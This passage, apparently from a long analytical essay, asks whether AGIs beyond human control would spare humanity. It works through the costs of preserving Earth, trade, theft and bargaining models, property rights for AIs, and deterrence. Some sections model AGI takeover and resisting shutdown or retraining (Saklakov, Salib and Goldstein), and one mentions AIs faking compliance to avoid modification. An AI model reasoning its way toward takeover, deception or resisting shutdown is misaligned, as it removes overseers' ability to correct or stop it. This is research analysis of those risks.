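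Lower levels of preservation would shorten the delay. For example, AGIs could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. Greenblatt ranks this as less demanding than preserving Earth, and guesses that keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth of all resources. Storing the scans would take hardly any material. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain and describe a diamond that stores 5 × 10²² bits per gram using two kinds of carbon atom. Scans of all eight billion people would fit into about 130 grams of it, or about seven kilograms of material with the storage density of DNA. Most of the effort would go into developing a scanner and scanning everyone before conditions on Earth became deadly.

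Impatience changes these sums completely. Suppose an AGI values next year's resources a little less than this year's, at a discount rate *r*. If preserving humans pushes all its plans back by a time *t*, it loses a fraction

1 − e^(−*rt*)

of the value of those plans. At 5 per cent a year, a delay of one month costs it 0.4 per cent, more than a hundred million times the loss from receding galaxies. To keep the cost of a month below one part in a million, the discount rate would have to be under about 0.0012 per cent a year. Distant galaxies also stop mattering to an impatient AGI. At 5 per cent, anything more than about 400 years away is worth less than a billionth of the same thing today. The resources of the first few decades then count for nearly everything, and this is when Earth makes up the largest part of them. Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason why slight concern for humans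 might fail to save them, but adds that an impatient AI would have less interest in taking over and would be more open to deals with humans.

### What a delay costs in a race

Among competing AGIs, a delay costs the one that waits far more than it costs all of them together. Imagine two AGIs of equal size that grow at the same rate, until one of them pauses to move people out of the way of its factories. If output doubles every *T* and the pause lasts *t*, its rival ends up 2^(*t*/*T*) times as large. The share of their combined output that remains to the AGI that paused is

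1 / (1 + 2^(*t*/*T*)).

It had half before the pause. The table gives its share afterwards.

| Length of the pause | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every month | Output doubles every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 49.7% | 46% | 33% |
| One month | 49% | 33% | 5% |
| One year | 33% | 0.02% | Practically nothing |

If an AGI's output doubled every year, it could spend a month making humans safe and fall only slightly behind a rival that didn't pause. If output doubled every month, a year's pause would leave it with about one four-thousandth of its rival's output, even though only one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe would have been lost in that time. Faster growth should also shorten the pause, because an AGI whose output doubles every week can build shelters or move into space sooner. How far it falls behind therefore depends on how many doublings it misses, so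 an estimate of the pause's length means little without a growth rate.

One AGI's lead over another may not last. If both eventually run into the same physical limit while resources are still unclaimed, the slower one can catch up. It is worse if the leader has already claimed the land, Mercury or the Sun by then. Even a short lead could matter far beyond the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to launch fusion-powered probes to every galaxy reachable at 80 per cent of the speed of light. An AGI that completed a swarm of solar collectors a week before its rivals could therefore launch all its probes before they launched any. If their probes flew at the same speed, its own would arrive first everywhere, though nobody knows whether a week's head start would be enough to hold a galaxy.

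Christiano makes the same distinction. Going a few days faster does not give a society of AIs noticeably more in the long run, but it can give one of them a much larger share. He thought that if humanity died after an AI takeover, the most likely reason would be conflict between powerful AIs, which might have to grow quickly or seize resources from humans to win. Greenblatt makes a similar exception to the low estimate for a massive industrial race in which AIs fail to coordinate. If all the AGIs waited equally long, their shares would not change and the cost would fall back to Ord's tiny figure, so an agreement to share the delay would be very valuable.

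Soares disagreed with Christiano about how likely such a race is. He thought a single AI could easily gain a decisive advantage, so he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources. If Soares is right, the race ends quickly and the winner then loses less by waiting, but humans have only one AI to depend on. If there are many AGIs and none can dominate the rest, the figures that assume no rivals don't apply to the early years.

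### How the cost falls

Guarding against humans also takes fewer resources as AGIs grow stronger. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it. A weak AGI might well find this persuasive. Christiano agreed that killing most humans could be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another reader of Soares's essay estimated that several superintelligent guards for every person would need little energy compared with the human bodies they guarded.

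The sunlight forgone by sparing Earth also shrinks as a share of what the AGIs collect in space. At some point early in the construction of a swarm, the collectors will catch as much light as falls on the whole of Earth, so the share will be 100%. Each further doubling of the swarm halves it, and after 31 doublings it is down to one part in 2.2 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm grows from one square kilometre to a full sphere in 31 years, doubling about every seven months on average. At that pace, the 31 doublings would take less than twenty years.

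Earth would hardly dim for most of the time AGIs spent dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors. More than half of Mercury's mass would leave the planet in the last four years, so nearly all the collectors that could block Earth's light would go up at the end. The AGIs would have to settle before then how to let the light through, while they might still be racing one another to finish.

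## What trade can secure while AGIs still need humans

An AGI that needs something from humans has a reason to leave them land and energy, even if it doesn't care about them. The obvious thing for humans to sell is work, which can be worth buying even when AGIs do every job better.

### Comparative advantage and its exception

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a LessWrong post, gives an example in which a human and an AI both make hamburgers and cat videos. The human uses 10,000 joules to make either one. The AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Suppose the human wants two hamburgers and the AI wants a video. Working alone, the human spends 20,000 joules and the AI spends 20. If the human makes the video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the human spends 10,000 joules and the AI spends 10, so both halve their energy use.

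The trade works because making a video takes the AI as much energy as making four hamburgers, but takes the human only as much as making one hamburger. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in videos. Both sides gain if the human sells a video for between one and four hamburgers, however inefficient the human is.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies this to jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may one day be better than humans at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. Suppose that in an hour, an AI can use one gigaflop of computing power to do either $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor can do $200 worth of medicine. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 between them. Using the AI as a doctor would be wasteful,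 even though it is five times as productive at medicine as the human.

Smith's argument depends on computing power being finite, which limits AI but not humans, because human brains don't use any. When readers objected that computing would become extremely cheap, Smith replied that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it, so there would always be something better for AI to do than the least valuable jobs.

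Even so, comparative advantage guarantees only that humans are worth hiring at some wage, which may be too low to live on. Nobody will pay a human more than it costs to get the same work from a machine. Smith's doctor does a fifth as much work in an hour as a gigaflop of computing, so an hour of the doctor's time can't sell for more than a fifth of the price of a gigaflop for an hour. If AGIs kept building chips until a gigaflop cost $10 an hour, the doctor could charge at most $2. Mohseni cites economic models in which wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work once machines can do every task.

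Smith conceded that his argument could fail because humans and computers both need energy. If energy is the only limit on computing, starving people to run more AI could be profitable. In a milder example of what markets can do, agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Smith thought the exception was unlikely to matter, partly because chips are hard to make. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years although energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting production. He also expected governments to tax AI or limit its energy use before people starved.

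When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he gave the exception much more prominence. He wrote that the economic danger is that AI will take the land and energy people need, and he called for laws to stop data centres from using too much of either. Once humans can no longer stop AGIs, neither the difficulty of making chips nor a legal limit on energy use is a reliable safeguard. The AGIs would be working to overcome the difficulty, and the limit would hold only if they chose to obey it.

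In the hamburger example, the AI saves 10 joules by trading, but it could make 500 videos if it took the 10,000 joules that the human was about to spend on one. Yudkowsky objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist, whereas real workers take up land and sunlight. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the goods Native Americans could sell were not necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could.

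A buyer may also have other suppliers. A billionaire would pay $77 for a biscuit if there were no other way to get one, but will buy it from a shop that charges much less. An AGI could even create the other supplier. The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with a partner to leaving that partner alone, and omits the option of replacing the partner with a better one. An AGI that values trade with whoever occupies a valley might do best to replace the humans there with machines and trade with those.

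### Why a thief might leave something behind

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that an AGI strong enough to rob humans at will might still hold back. He imagines an AGI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own and produce. His benchmark is a world in which governments can still punish theft. He then drops that assumption and considers three situations, each worse for humans than the last.

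In the mildest case, several AGIs each control a territory and can rob the humans there, but not those in a rival's territory. If the local AGI takes everything, some of the humans permanently move their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The local AGI might therefore do better by skimming a moderate amount each year. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The AGIs never pay for zinc, because skimming is always more profitable, but competition limits how much they take.

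This protection works only if at least one rival takes less and people can carry their livelihood with them. Miners can take their skills and some machinery across a border but not the ore, and farmers can't take their fields. The AGIs could also end the competition by agreeing to take the same amount everywhere.

Suppose next that humans have nowhere to flee. Thompson argues that an AGI with a monopoly on theft has an interest in how much humans produce, much as a dictator who expects to rule for decades has an interest in next year's harvest. The AGI can take *S* now, after which demoralised humans produce so little that it gets only *s* in each later period. Or it can take a tax of *T* in every period and leave humans enough to make work worthwhile. With a discount factor *d*, the tax is at least as good as the theft if

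*T* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *ds* / (1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

Suppose an AGI can steal 100 once and then 5 a period, or tax 30 a period. It will choose the tax if its discount factor *d* is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. When *d* is 0.9, the tax is worth 300 and the theft 145. When *d* is 0.5, the tax is worth 60 and the theft 105. The same formula applies to an AGI with rivals, where *T* is the amount it skims and *s* is what it can get after some humans have left.

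Thompson expects AGIs, which need not die, to be patient enough to pass this test. He warns that training AI to care only about the short term, as a safety measure, could backfire. A patient AGI might commit to a fixed tax so that humans would invest more. But Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to a slave owner. An owner who wanted output over a long period would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that they raised production. Humans would survive under such an owner, but probably with worse lives than they had before AI.

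In Thompson's bleakest case, the AGI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Humans can respond by producing only what they need, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. An AGI that wants more zinc must then pay before anyone produces it. It will pay if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as what it could gain by ignoring humans. If the zinc is worth 50 on delivery and ignoring humans is worth 40, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. Thompson adapts this model from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, where traders too weak to resist could still withhold goods they had not yet produced.

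All three arguments assume that the value lies in what humans will produce later. An AGI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, but it can take the mine. Thompson explains in a footnote that he expects it to leave the mine in human hands because it might have better uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering, which would give humans a comparative advantage in zinc. His conclusions therefore depend on human output being worth more to the AGI than the land, energy and materials humans use, which Yudkowsky disputes.

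The result of the tax example changes if the AGI can run the mine with robots after driving humans off, and so get 40 a period instead of 5. Because 40 is more than the tax of 30, theft is then better for the AGI at every discount factor. Even if the robots took ten periods to install and the AGI got nothing in the meantime, it would evict the humans if its discount factor were above about 0.972. The long horizon that Thompson counts on to restrain an AGI would instead make it willing to wait for the robots.

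Thompson briefly considers an AGI that needs nothing from humans. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from them, but that its pollution might harm them, and they could then pay it to stop. The greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But having a strong reason to pay does not mean humans would have anything the AGI wants. And an AGI with an insatiable goal (one that more resources always serve) could still want the land humans occupy, even if it had no use for their labor.

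### How much an AGI must need humans

Mohseni's model makes it possible to calculate how useful humans must be. There is one unit of resources in total, and humans get a share *x* of it. Their welfare is

1 − e^(−*sx*),

so each addition to their share helps them less than the one before. The number *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, which gives a welfare of 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*. To be as well off as before, humans need a share for which

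1 − e^(−*sx*) = 1 − e^(−1),

which means *sx* = 1, or *x* = 1/*s*. If AI makes land and energy 100 times as productive for humans, they can match their old welfare with 1 per cent of all resources.

The AGI in this part of the model cares only about its own output. If it kept every resource but had no human help, it would produce a fraction *θ* of its full output. This fraction is its independence. With human help it is fully productive but has to give up the human share, so it produces 1 − *x* of its full output. It gains from the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, and so will never give humans more than 1 − *θ*. Humans need more than 1/*s* to be better off than before AI. A share that satisfies both sides exists only if

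*θ* < 1 − 1/*s*.

When *s* is 100, trade can keep humans above the pre-AI baseline only while the AGI's independence is below 0.99. When *s* is 3, the value in Mohseni's main illustration, the limit is about 0.67. The limit can be lower than the formula gives, because human workers and their institutions need some minimum share to function. If that minimum is 5 per cent, the limit cannot exceed 0.95, no matter how productive AI makes human land and energy.

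Comparative advantage shows only that humans add something, which means *θ* is below 1, but in Mohseni's model humans must add more than they need to consume.

The condition does not depend on the AGI's capability. An AGI ten times as capable gains ten times as much from human help, but also gives up ten times as much by leaving humans the same share. In principle, then, a vastly superior AGI could keep trading with humans if it still needed them, and a fairly modest one could stop if it didn't. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires humans, as well as how capable AI is.

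A limit of 0.99 leaves plenty of room today, because AI depends on people to build power stations, run chip factories and repair both. Mohseni expects this dependence to end once AI can do all the work humans do and robots can complete the supply chain for computing. AGIs can already do the intellectual work, so how long trade lasts may depend on when robots can do the rest. But the claim that independence rises with capability is an assumption of the model. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, as some economists think possible, the dependence might never end.

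Even if a deal exists that would leave humans better off than before AI, they may not get it. An AGI with all the bargaining power offers the smallest share that keeps humans working and that they would rather accept than refuse. Suppose *s* is 3, the minimum working share is 5 per cent, and humans would lose half their pre-AI welfare if talks broke down. The AGI then offers them about 13 per cent of resources, which leaves them with half the welfare they had before AI. It can offer this little even if it would produce nothing without them, because refusing would leave them no better off.

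Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A mutually beneficial share existed in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining left humans above their old welfare in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. In an illustration where an AGI's independence and bargaining power grow together, trade stops keeping humans above their old welfare once independence reaches about 0.34, roughly half the theoretical limit.

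### Rival buyers and rival sellers

Competition among AGIs can improve these terms. Suppose several AGIs want to work with the human population and only one can. The winner produces 1 − *x* of its full output, and each loser produces *θ*. Every AGI is willing to raise its offer until winning is no better than losing, which happens when

*x* = 1 − *θ*.

Humans then receive the whole value of their contribution instead of the least they would accept. The AGIs bid the human share up to 10 per cent if their independence is 0.9, but only to 0.5 per cent if it is 0.995, which is half of what humans need when *s* is 100. More bidders would not raise the share, because none would offer more than human help was worth. The AGIs may not bid against each other at all if they are copies of one model or work for one developer, since they might then negotiate as a single buyer.

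The bidding also assumes that humans sell as one party. Suppose three regions could each maintain the chip factories an AGI relies on, and the AGI needs only one region to do so. The regions can undercut each other until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal. In Mohseni's model, such competition makes sellers lose the value of their contribution, however badly the AGI needs it. To keep that value, they must control a chokepoint, something the AGI cannot get from anyone else. A coalition that controlled all the factories would have one.

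Whoever controls what the AGI depends on keeps the gains from trade. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, that is an elite of 5 per cent of the population. The elite stays above its pre-AI welfare without any care from the AGI until the AGI's independence reaches about 0.92. At 0.5, everyone else already needs a good deal of care from the AGI to stay above theirs. The gap is due to two further assumptions, that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If both were set to the elite's levels, the majority would also need no care at 0.5.

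With many AGIs and many humans, both buyers and sellers would compete, and the price of human work would depend on which side was scarcer. There are eight billion potential human sellers, and AGIs would need them for fewer and fewer tasks. Unless humans organised, they would probably undercut one another. A cartel covering most of humanity would be very hard to maintain, because each AGI could offer some members a better deal for leaving.

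### What happened to working horses

Working horses are the usual historical test of these arguments. Machines did not reduce their numbers at first. The United States had 4.8 million horses, mules and donkeys in 1850, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. By 1915, after railways and steam engines had spread across the country, it had 26.5 million horses and mules, according to figures collected in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007). In England the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. Trains had taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled wagons over short distances, as the economic historian Gregory Clark explains in a passage quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*.

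Then engines took over those jobs as well. Kilby gives 18.9 million American horses and mules in 1930, 7.6 million in 1950 and 3.1 million in 1960, which was 88 per cent below the peak. The Ashburton Guardian's *Fewer Horses* (1935) reported a British census count of about 1.88 million horses in 1924 and 1.25 million in 1934.

Horses still had a comparative advantage. Clark observes that all of them could have kept working at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that American horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres in 1915. Between 1880 and 1920, farm draft animals alone consumed the output of roughly 22 per cent of harvested cropland. A farmer with a tractor could sell those crops or grow something else. Tractors were also cheaper to run. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba,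 1959) cites a study from the American South in which replacing mules with a tractor cut operating expenses for some tasks by up to half. From 1948 to 1958, the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food was about 40 per cent of the number that disappeared from farms.

By 1910, demand for horses had been growing for sixty years, but this was weak evidence that it would continue. Good wages while machines do only some jobs are similarly weak evidence about what will happen once machines do all of them. Smith describes an economic model by Korinek and Suh in which machines keep making human labour more valuable until they take over the last task, when wages suddenly drop.

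The comparison between humans and horses fits badly in several ways. Horses owned nothing, and people decided how many of them to breed. Humans own the land, so they could live on rent without working, as long as AGIs respected their title to it. Unlike horses, humans can also learn new trades and refuse to work until they get better terms. These differences help only while AGIs still respect human property or want human labour.

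The number of horses also recovered. An industry survey put the American population at 9.2 million in 2003, about three times the figure for 1960. Kilby cautions that other surveys gave much lower totals and that records between those dates are poor, but she is fairly confident that numbers have risen steadily since the 1950s. People keep most of these horses for riding and company rather than for ploughing or hauling, so the recovery is better evidence that owners' affection can sustain a population than that trade can.

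## Law, property and penalties among AGIs

Humans with nothing left to sell could still live on rent and dividends, as many retired people do now, if AGIs respected their property. In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson recommended aiming for this. In Mohseni's summary of the argument, a law that all parties accept matters most. Hanson compared the problem to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees can do well among people whose values they don't share, as long as those people don't rob them.

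Hanson later made a similar forecast. In a passage reproduced in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), he wrote that the most likely future "looks like lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs, and law and competition push the AIs to behave well.

### Why AGIs might respect human property

The argument from law has three premises: AGIs need secure property among themselves, seizing the property of one class of owners makes every owner's property less secure, and humans are owners. If all three are true, AGIs have a selfish reason to leave human property alone, even if they don't need human work or care about humans.

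In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. They could change the Constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi's main answer is that people everywhere would stop working and investing for fear of being next. Assadi cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot account for the whole collapse.

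AGIs need property law only if they are separate agents that cannot fully trust one another. A single dominant AGI would not need it, nor would a group that coordinated well enough to act as one. Assadi doubts that AGIs will coordinate that well. They could show one another their code, but neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They could also jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. If AGIs are competing, they probably need some property law, but it is less clear that this law has to cover humans.

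### Could AGIs draw a line that excludes humans?

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, objected that property rights are useful because they encourage productive agents to work and invest. He argued that AGIs could seize the property of everyone who produces nothing, and productive AGIs would still feel safe. Assadi replied that today's most capable AI will also become obsolete and have to live on its savings, so it would not want a rule that lets others rob the obsolete. An AGI that expected to stay useful forever might still avoid seizing property, because the weaker AGIs it employed could become afraid and demand higher wages.

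The fear need not be great. Suppose an AGI's property yields one unit a year, and seizing human property would add a fraction *h* to that. The seizure also sets a precedent, which creates a probability *ε* each year that the AGI will lose everything. With a discount factor *d*, its property is worth 1 / (1 − *d*) if it leaves humans alone and (1 + *h*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *ε*)) if it robs them. Leaving them alone is at least as good if

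*h* ≤ *dε* / (1 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.99 and humans own 1 per cent as much as the AGI does, an added risk *ε* of about one in 10,000 a year is enough to protect them. The risk needed is smaller if humans own less. But if the precedent does not threaten the AGI at all, *ε* is zero, and robbing humans is profitable however little they own.

Whether AGIs' worry about their own retirement leads them to protect humans depends on whether they can find a dividing line that no AGI will ever cross. Obsolescence is a poor choice because any AGI may become obsolete. Biology is a much better one because no AGI will ever become biological. AGIs could therefore protect retired AGIs and still exclude humans.

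Legal systems have often protected some kinds of property and not others. When the United States abolished slavery, it rightly eliminated an enormous amount of what the law had treated as property, almost entirely without compensating slaveholders, and other kinds of property survived. Humans also take land from wild animals without making human landowners nervous. Assadi argues that humans fail to trade with animals such as ants mainly because the two cannot communicate, whereas AGIs and humans can talk. But talking would be of limited use if humans had nothing to offer in trade.

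Assadi also doubts that AGIs would divide the world into AIs and humans, when they could just as naturally form coalitions that include both. This is more convincing if their finances are connected, because seizing human property would then also hurt AGIs. For example, AGIs and humans might hold shares in the same companies, or an AGI might invest its savings in mortgages on human homes. People who ran as software would make the division even less clear, because a rule against them might threaten AGIs that run on the same kind of hardware.

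### Owning something that has lost its value

Even a law that fully protected human property would protect humans unequally. A tenant with no savings would gain little from a guarantee against land theft. People without property would depend on relatives, charity or a human government with wealth to tax.

AGIs that controlled the legislature could take most of the value of human property through taxes, without stealing it. A landowner who had to sell 3 per cent of the remaining land every year to pay a tax would have about 5 per cent of the original holding after a century. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers the reverse case, in which human governments tax AIs so heavily that the AIs' property rights become trivial. It notes that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote either, yet few governments tax them that heavily, because this would destroy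 the gains from doing business with them. Humans who only collected rent would not have this protection, since AGIs would lose no production by taxing them.

AGIs could also take human property by compulsory purchase, as governments do now to build railways. They might pay a farm's owner only what it was worth as a farm, even if it was worth a thousand times more as a site for computers. Other AGIs would not need to fear such a law if it exempted their property or paid them better.

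Outbidding would affect some humans much more than others. If AGIs bid up the price of land, people who owned fields could become very rich, while people who owned only a flat might be unable to buy food. Both outcomes would be legitimate under property law.

Finally, an owner can keep legal title to property that has become useless. A farmer's deed does not cover sunlight that has yet to reach the farm, so an AGI with solar collectors in space could darken the fields without trespassing. An AGI could also lawfully ruin them with waste heat. To keep land habitable, the law would have to give landowners rights against such harm, and AGIs would have to honour those rights in orbit as well as on the ground.

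Assadi does not expect law to protect humans perfectly. Assadi thinks that AGIs will own most property in any case and that some humans may lose theirs in wars or revolutions. Assadi guesses that the risk of an outcome such as extinction or enslavement is 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

### The Cherokees and Hyderabad

Treaties between strong states and weaker peoples give some idea of how such promises work. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which Assadi says might have let them live on about a tenth of their land. The United States would have taken the rest. The Cherokees took up modern farming, adopted a government similar to the American one, and had treaties with the United States. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration abandoned the treaties. In 1832 the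 Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory, but nobody enforced the ruling. Soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokees west in 1838, and thousands died.

Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even from a selfish American point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars against them became more costly. Even if that is true, white landowners did not conclude that the government would take their farms next, and Americans kept buying land and investing in it. The seizure unsettled other Native Americans but left most other owners feeling secure, and AGIs might likewise feel secure if human property were seized.

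The treaty between Britain and Hyderabad, a large state in southern India, lasted much longer. In 1798 its ruler, the Nizam, gave up an independent foreign policy and agreed to pay for British East India Company troops to protect him. He later had to hand over territory to pay for them. But the dynasty kept its throne and great wealth for as long as the British ruled India. Assadi notes that it lost them only in 1948, after the British had left and the new Indian state had sent in its army.

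The British had practical reasons to keep their treaty with the Nizam of Hyderabad. He paid for troops, governed millions of people on their behalf, and stayed loyal during the rebellion of 1857. AGIs that needed nothing from humans would have no comparable reason to keep an agreement with them. The treaty also protected the Nizam far more than his subjects, so a similar arrangement with AGIs might keep a few human owners alive and wealthy but do little for anyone else.

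Assadi accepts only one total seizure as clearly profitable, that of Tasmania, where British colonists shared no legal system with the people they displaced and found no authority to negotiate with. Assadi concludes that AIs should join the human legal system gradually, before the gap in ability between AIs and humans becomes as large as the gap was in Tasmania.

### Rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They argue that current law pushes humans and AGIs into a fight. An AGI is its developer's property, and the developer will want to switch it off or retrain it if its goals are slightly wrong. The AGI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to strike first. A human promise not to switch it off would not help much, because humans could break it whenever that suited them. Contracts for ordinary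 goods and services give both sides a continuing income that a war would destroy.

Mutual attack remains possible even then, because each side will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, to show by making a sacrifice that they intend to cooperate. The rights would come with duties, such as not buying weapons and not letting AIs improve their own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped an AI to escape control, because the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein advise against giving AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely.

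Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for AIs of moderate power, which could threaten humans but would still face risks in a war and gain from trade. The most powerful AIs might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from attacking them. For those AIs, they write, granting or withholding rights makes no difference, because "we are dead either way". Their proposal therefore applies mainly to the years before humans lose the ability to stop AGIs. Assadi's argument is meant to work later too, because it relies on what AGIs owe one another rather than on trade with humans.

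Peace can fail even when both sides would gain from it. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so each prefers any deal that gives it more. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that two obstacles to such deals are especially likely between humans and AIs.

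One obstacle to a deal is poor information, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and humans and AIs may interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose humans think they have an even chance of winning but the AI puts its own chance at 80 per cent. Humans then demand at least 40 per cent of resources and the AI demands at least 64 per cent, which together exceed the total available.

The other obstacle is that neither side can commit to keeping a deal, which is a particular problem when AI is improving quickly. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and the AI has an even chance of winning today but will have a 90 per cent chance next year. Next year it will refuse any share below 72 per cent, which leaves humans with 28 per cent at most. Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight now for an expected 40 per cent, although both sides would be better off if the AI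 could commit to not renegotiating.

Newer proposals also try to replace control with agreement. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that AIs threatened with modification or deletion have reason to fake compliance, and calls for a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and AIs. Barnett similarly argues for legal rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, saying they would reduce AIs' need to deceive. Both proposals are easiest to defend while humans still have something to offer AIs or withhold from them.

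### When threats stop working

Humans who cannot offer AGIs anything might still be able to hurt them. Mohseni's model includes this as the cost of conflict, *γ*, the fraction of its full output that an AGI would lose if bargaining failed. If AI makes resources *s* times as productive for humans, they need a share 1/*s* to match their pre-AI welfare. An AGI that does not care about them can accept a deal that leaves them better off than that only if

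1/*s* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*,

where *θ* is its independence. Once it is fully independent, *θ* is 1 and the condition becomes 1/*s* < *γ*. The damage that humans or their allies can do must exceed the share humans need.

If *s* is 100, humans need 1 per cent of resources, and being able to destroy 10 per cent of an AGI's output is more than enough to keep them safe. But if its output grows a hundredfold while the damage humans can do stays the same, the penalty falls to 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the share they need. Humans could still be safe if that share had shrunk just as fast, to 0.01 per cent. Mohseni doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts they need only so far.

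A threat can keep deterring AGIs if the damage it would do grows with their economy. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than humans. This works as long as all AGIs depend on the same few factories. The fear of setting a precedent has the advantage of growing with an AGI's wealth, because an AGI that becomes a hundred times as rich also has a hundred times as much to lose if its own property becomes insecure.

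Threats can also provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a single AGI that earns *r* in each period and faces a probability *p* that humans will shut it down. It can instead take over at a one-off cost *C*. The takeover always succeeds, but the AGI earns nothing during that period. With a discount factor *d*, taking over pays if

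*C* < *dr* / (1 − *d*) − *r* / (1 − *d*(1 − *p*)).

If *d* is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent in each period, the AGI would give up almost 49 periods' earnings to remove the danger. At 0.1 per cent it would give up about eight, and at 0.01 per cent it would not take over even if *C* were zero. In this model, humans might shut the AGI down however well it behaves. An AGI has less reason to attack if it can avoid a penalty by leaving humans alone. Saklakov does not solve the case of many AGIs, where an attack on humans might also draw their allies into the conflict.

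### Who enforces the law

The Cherokees won a court ruling that nobody was willing to enforce. Humans among AGIs could easily end up in the same position, because a single AGI could start the seizure of property. Filan imagined that each AGI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. With a hundred AGIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 39 per cent. If that AGI goes unpunished, the others have less reason to hold back.

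Assadi suggests that AGIs might police one another because seizing property would undermine the whole system. Mohseni is less hopeful, arguing that once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or a constraint inside each AGI, which is itself a form of alignment.

Self-interest could be enough to make AGIs stop a lone offender from attacking humans. Suppose an AGI with property worth 1,000 believes that ignoring a raid on human farms would raise its risk of losing everything by 1 percentage point. It gains by spending anything less than 10 to stop the raid, even if it doesn't care about the farmers. Ten AGIs in this position would each prefer that another one paid, but they may already share a police force to protect their own property. Extending that protection to humans might then add little to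 the cost.

An enforcer that wants only order has no reason to object to an orderly change in the law. AGIs could agree that all human land titles will expire in fifty years and publish a formula for dividing the land. No AGI would have broken a rule or gained an unfair advantage, so the enforcer would have nobody to punish. It might evict the humans itself when their titles expired. Even if an enforcer did punish an AGI for seizing human farms, it could fine the AGI and keep the farms instead of returning them.

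AGIs with enough power to block an agreement like that would do so only if they expected to lose by it. They might lose because their own investments are linked to human property. Otherwise, they would have to care about humans, though perhaps not very much. If ten AGIs planned to divide humans' land equally, an AGI with a veto would have to value what happens to humans more than it valued a tenth of that land.

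## How much care for humans is enough

Estimates of how much care is enough range from a billionth or less to nearly 100 per cent. Christiano thinks AIs need not kill anyone if they devote even a billionth of their resources to what humans want, and he and Soares have argued at length about AIs that devote only a trillionth. In Mohseni's model, human welfare may need more than 99.9 per cent of the weight in an AGI's decisions. Both positions are theoretical, because today's language models are the only AIs anyone can test.

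### The dispute over slight kindness

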